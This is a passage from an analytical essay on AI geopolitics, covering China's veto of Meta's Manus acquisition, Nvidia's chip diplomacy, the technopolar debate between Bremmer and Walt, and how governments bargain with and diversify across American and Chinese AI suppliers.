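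The Chinese government based its claim on where the business came from. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, which let officials disregard the registration in Singapore. *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), by the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou, calls this "substance over form". He says regulators look at where a company developed its technology, where its data came from and whether its key people still have ties to China. He thinks they probably saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade their control, which would have made them less willing to accept the sale.

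Meta said the purchase had complied with the law but still moved to undo it. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June the company had cut Manus off from its operations and data. That month *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) relayed a report that the early investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund were planning a $2 billion buyback. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (Caixin, 2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back. By early September Manus was operating independently under its founders again, according to *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026).

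Several parties wanted Manus, and it had physically moved out of China, but China could still veto the sale. Having two founders inside the country must have helped China. Meta also had a lot to lose there, even though its social networks do not operate in the country. Advertisers based in China brought it about $18 billion in 2024, or 11 percent of its revenue, and a $2 billion start-up was hardly worth risking that income in a dispute.

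Some observers saw the order partly as a bargaining chip before a meeting between Xi and Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. If so, Beijing did not trade it away, since Meta had returned the company before Xi went to Washington in September. This suggests that Chinese officials cared about Manus itself or the example the order would set.

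Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, predicted that founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Founders may also decide to start their companies abroad. Beijing would then keep its veto over existing firms but have fewer new ones to use it on.

### Nvidia in Washington and Beijing

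Nvidia has worked harder than any frontier developer to win over both the American and Chinese governments. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for exports of the H20, the chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, flew to Beijing within days and told officials there how important China was to the company. Nvidia had also just promised to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years.

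In July Nvidia briefly seemed to have persuaded both Washington and Beijing. Huang met Trump at the White House, and Nvidia soon announced that the US government had assured it that H20 licences would be granted. By then Huang was back in Beijing, where he praised Chinese AI models at a trade fair and met the commerce minister.

Huang's best argument in Washington hurt him in Beijing. He told American officials that selling chips to Chinese developers would keep those developers dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, repeated the argument on television and said he wanted the developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese leaders were reportedly insulted. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia denied that its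 chips contained back doors.

Every sale needed both governments' approval, so an offer from Beijing could not replace a licence from Washington, and Nvidia could not play the two governments against each other. The later arrangements, under which Washington would take a share of the revenue, did not change this.

A developer that tried to sell a restricted model in China would face the same difficulty, and would probably find it harder to replace the lost sales. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to someone else what it cannot sell to Alibaba. The comparison is limited, though, because China wants to make its own chips and stop relying on American suppliers. A government that has no plans to build its own models may be easier to satisfy.

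### The technopolar thesis

*The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay by Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that a few technology companies had become powers in their own right, with a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they had built. After rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, all without an order from a court or government agency.

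Bremmer divided companies into those that want a single world market, those that align themselves with their home government, and those whose founders expect technology to outgrow the state. A developer that plays states against each other belongs in the first group, because it needs borders to stay open.

He has revised the thesis twice. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), written with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, he argued that governments could not regulate AI without including developers in the decisions, since the companies controlled the technology and understood it best. By 2025, in *The Technopolar Paradox*, he was more worried about technology companies and governments combining their power. He saw American technology leaders gaining influence inside the state, and the Chinese state bringing its own companies under control. In both countries, it had become harder for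 a global company to stay independent.

In a 2021 reply to the original essay, the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states still had the upper hand because they control territory and armed forces and make the laws on which companies' contracts and property depend. His argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because a frontier developer needs far more land and electricity than a social network does. Singh and Reuel's point about the power grid also applies here, since a government can cut off a data center's electricity without understanding the models that run there.

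Elon Musk's businesses are the best evidence for Bremmer's argument. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts during a public quarrel with Musk. Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Officials who reviewed the contracts reportedly found that the government could not do without most of them. SpaceX now owns xAI, so at least one frontier developer has a parent company that the US government would struggle to replace.

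Manus and the June 2026 order support Walt's argument. In both cases, a government exerted power over people and services well outside its territory because the company had something valuable inside that territory. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February is mixed evidence. A private company kept limits that the military wanted removed, which fits the technopolar thesis. But it relied heavily on American courts, which are part of the state, to limit the damage.

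These cases suggest that a company's bargaining power depends less on its wealth than on whether anyone can replace it soon. Nobody else could provide a service like Starlink to Ukraine at short notice in 2022, whereas Washington had several suppliers of capable language models in 2026. Bremmer's thesis would therefore have much more support if one developer moved years ahead of the others, though a government that saw this coming might act before the company became irreplaceable.

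Walt's argument also explains less than it seems to. It is a good guide to who would win an open fight between a government and a developer, but governments avoid most such fights because they can lose a lot even by winning. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Britain could have done great harm to the company's British operations, but it could not have made OpenAI build a data centre.

### Governments that play developers against each other

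Developers also have to compete with one another for government business. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered American federal agencies their models for $1. Google then charged 47 cents, and in September xAI agreed to 42 cents for eighteen months.

A small example shows what such competition is worth to a buyer. Suppose a health ministry values one developer's model at 100 a year and a competitor's model at 90, and serving it would cost either developer 20. If only the better model is available, the ministry and the developer have 80 to share. Nash's rule gives them 40 each, so the ministry pays 60.

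If the competitor is willing to sell at cost, the ministry could get 70 by buying from it, so only 10 is left to share with the first developer. The ministry gets 75 and the developer keeps 5. The ministry still buys the better model, but the price falls to 25, less than half the original.

The saving depends on how similar the models are. If the competitor's model were worth only 40 to the ministry, the ministry's outside option would be 20 and it would pay 50. Developers can also make switching harder, for example by adapting a model to the ministry's records until another company would need months to catch up. A ministry therefore benefits from keeping its records in a form that other models can use, even if it never intends to change supplier.

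A foreign government that worries about Washington cutting it off needs a supplier based outside the United States, because competition between American developers does not protect it from that risk.

### Combining American and Chinese suppliers

A country that relies on one American model might estimate a 10 percent chance each year of losing access to it. Losing access would cost the country 300, so its expected loss is 30 a year. Keeping a second supplier ready would cost 10 a year. If that supplier is also American and the same order would cut off both, the country pays the 10 and its expected loss is still 30.

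A Chinese supplier works better. Suppose it would reduce the damage from an American cut-off to 60, but has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when needed, regardless of what Washington does. The expected loss falls to 8.4, and the cost of the second supplier brings the total to 18.4, so the country is better off than with the American model alone.

But Washington may dislike the arrangement. If buying from China makes an American cut-off more likely, the country gains less. In this example, the combination stops being worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off rises above about 24 percent, or about 33 percent if the country runs the Chinese model from downloaded weights on its own machines.

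Malaysia has already faced this problem. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips, alongside a model from DeepSeek. American officials noticed at once, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Malaysia had good reason to be careful because its fast-growing data-centre industry depended on Nvidia chips. That October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included cooperation on export controls.

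Singapore has combined American and Chinese suppliers more quietly. Its national AI programme had built language models for Southeast Asia on open-weight models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen version probably attracted less pressure because it required no Chinese hardware and because American companies use Qwen too.

The UAE has gone furthest in separating chips from models. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get American chips, but in September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen that runs on chips from the American company Cerebras. The US government can count the chips exported to Abu Dhabi and attach conditions to them, but it has much less control over which model weights people there download.
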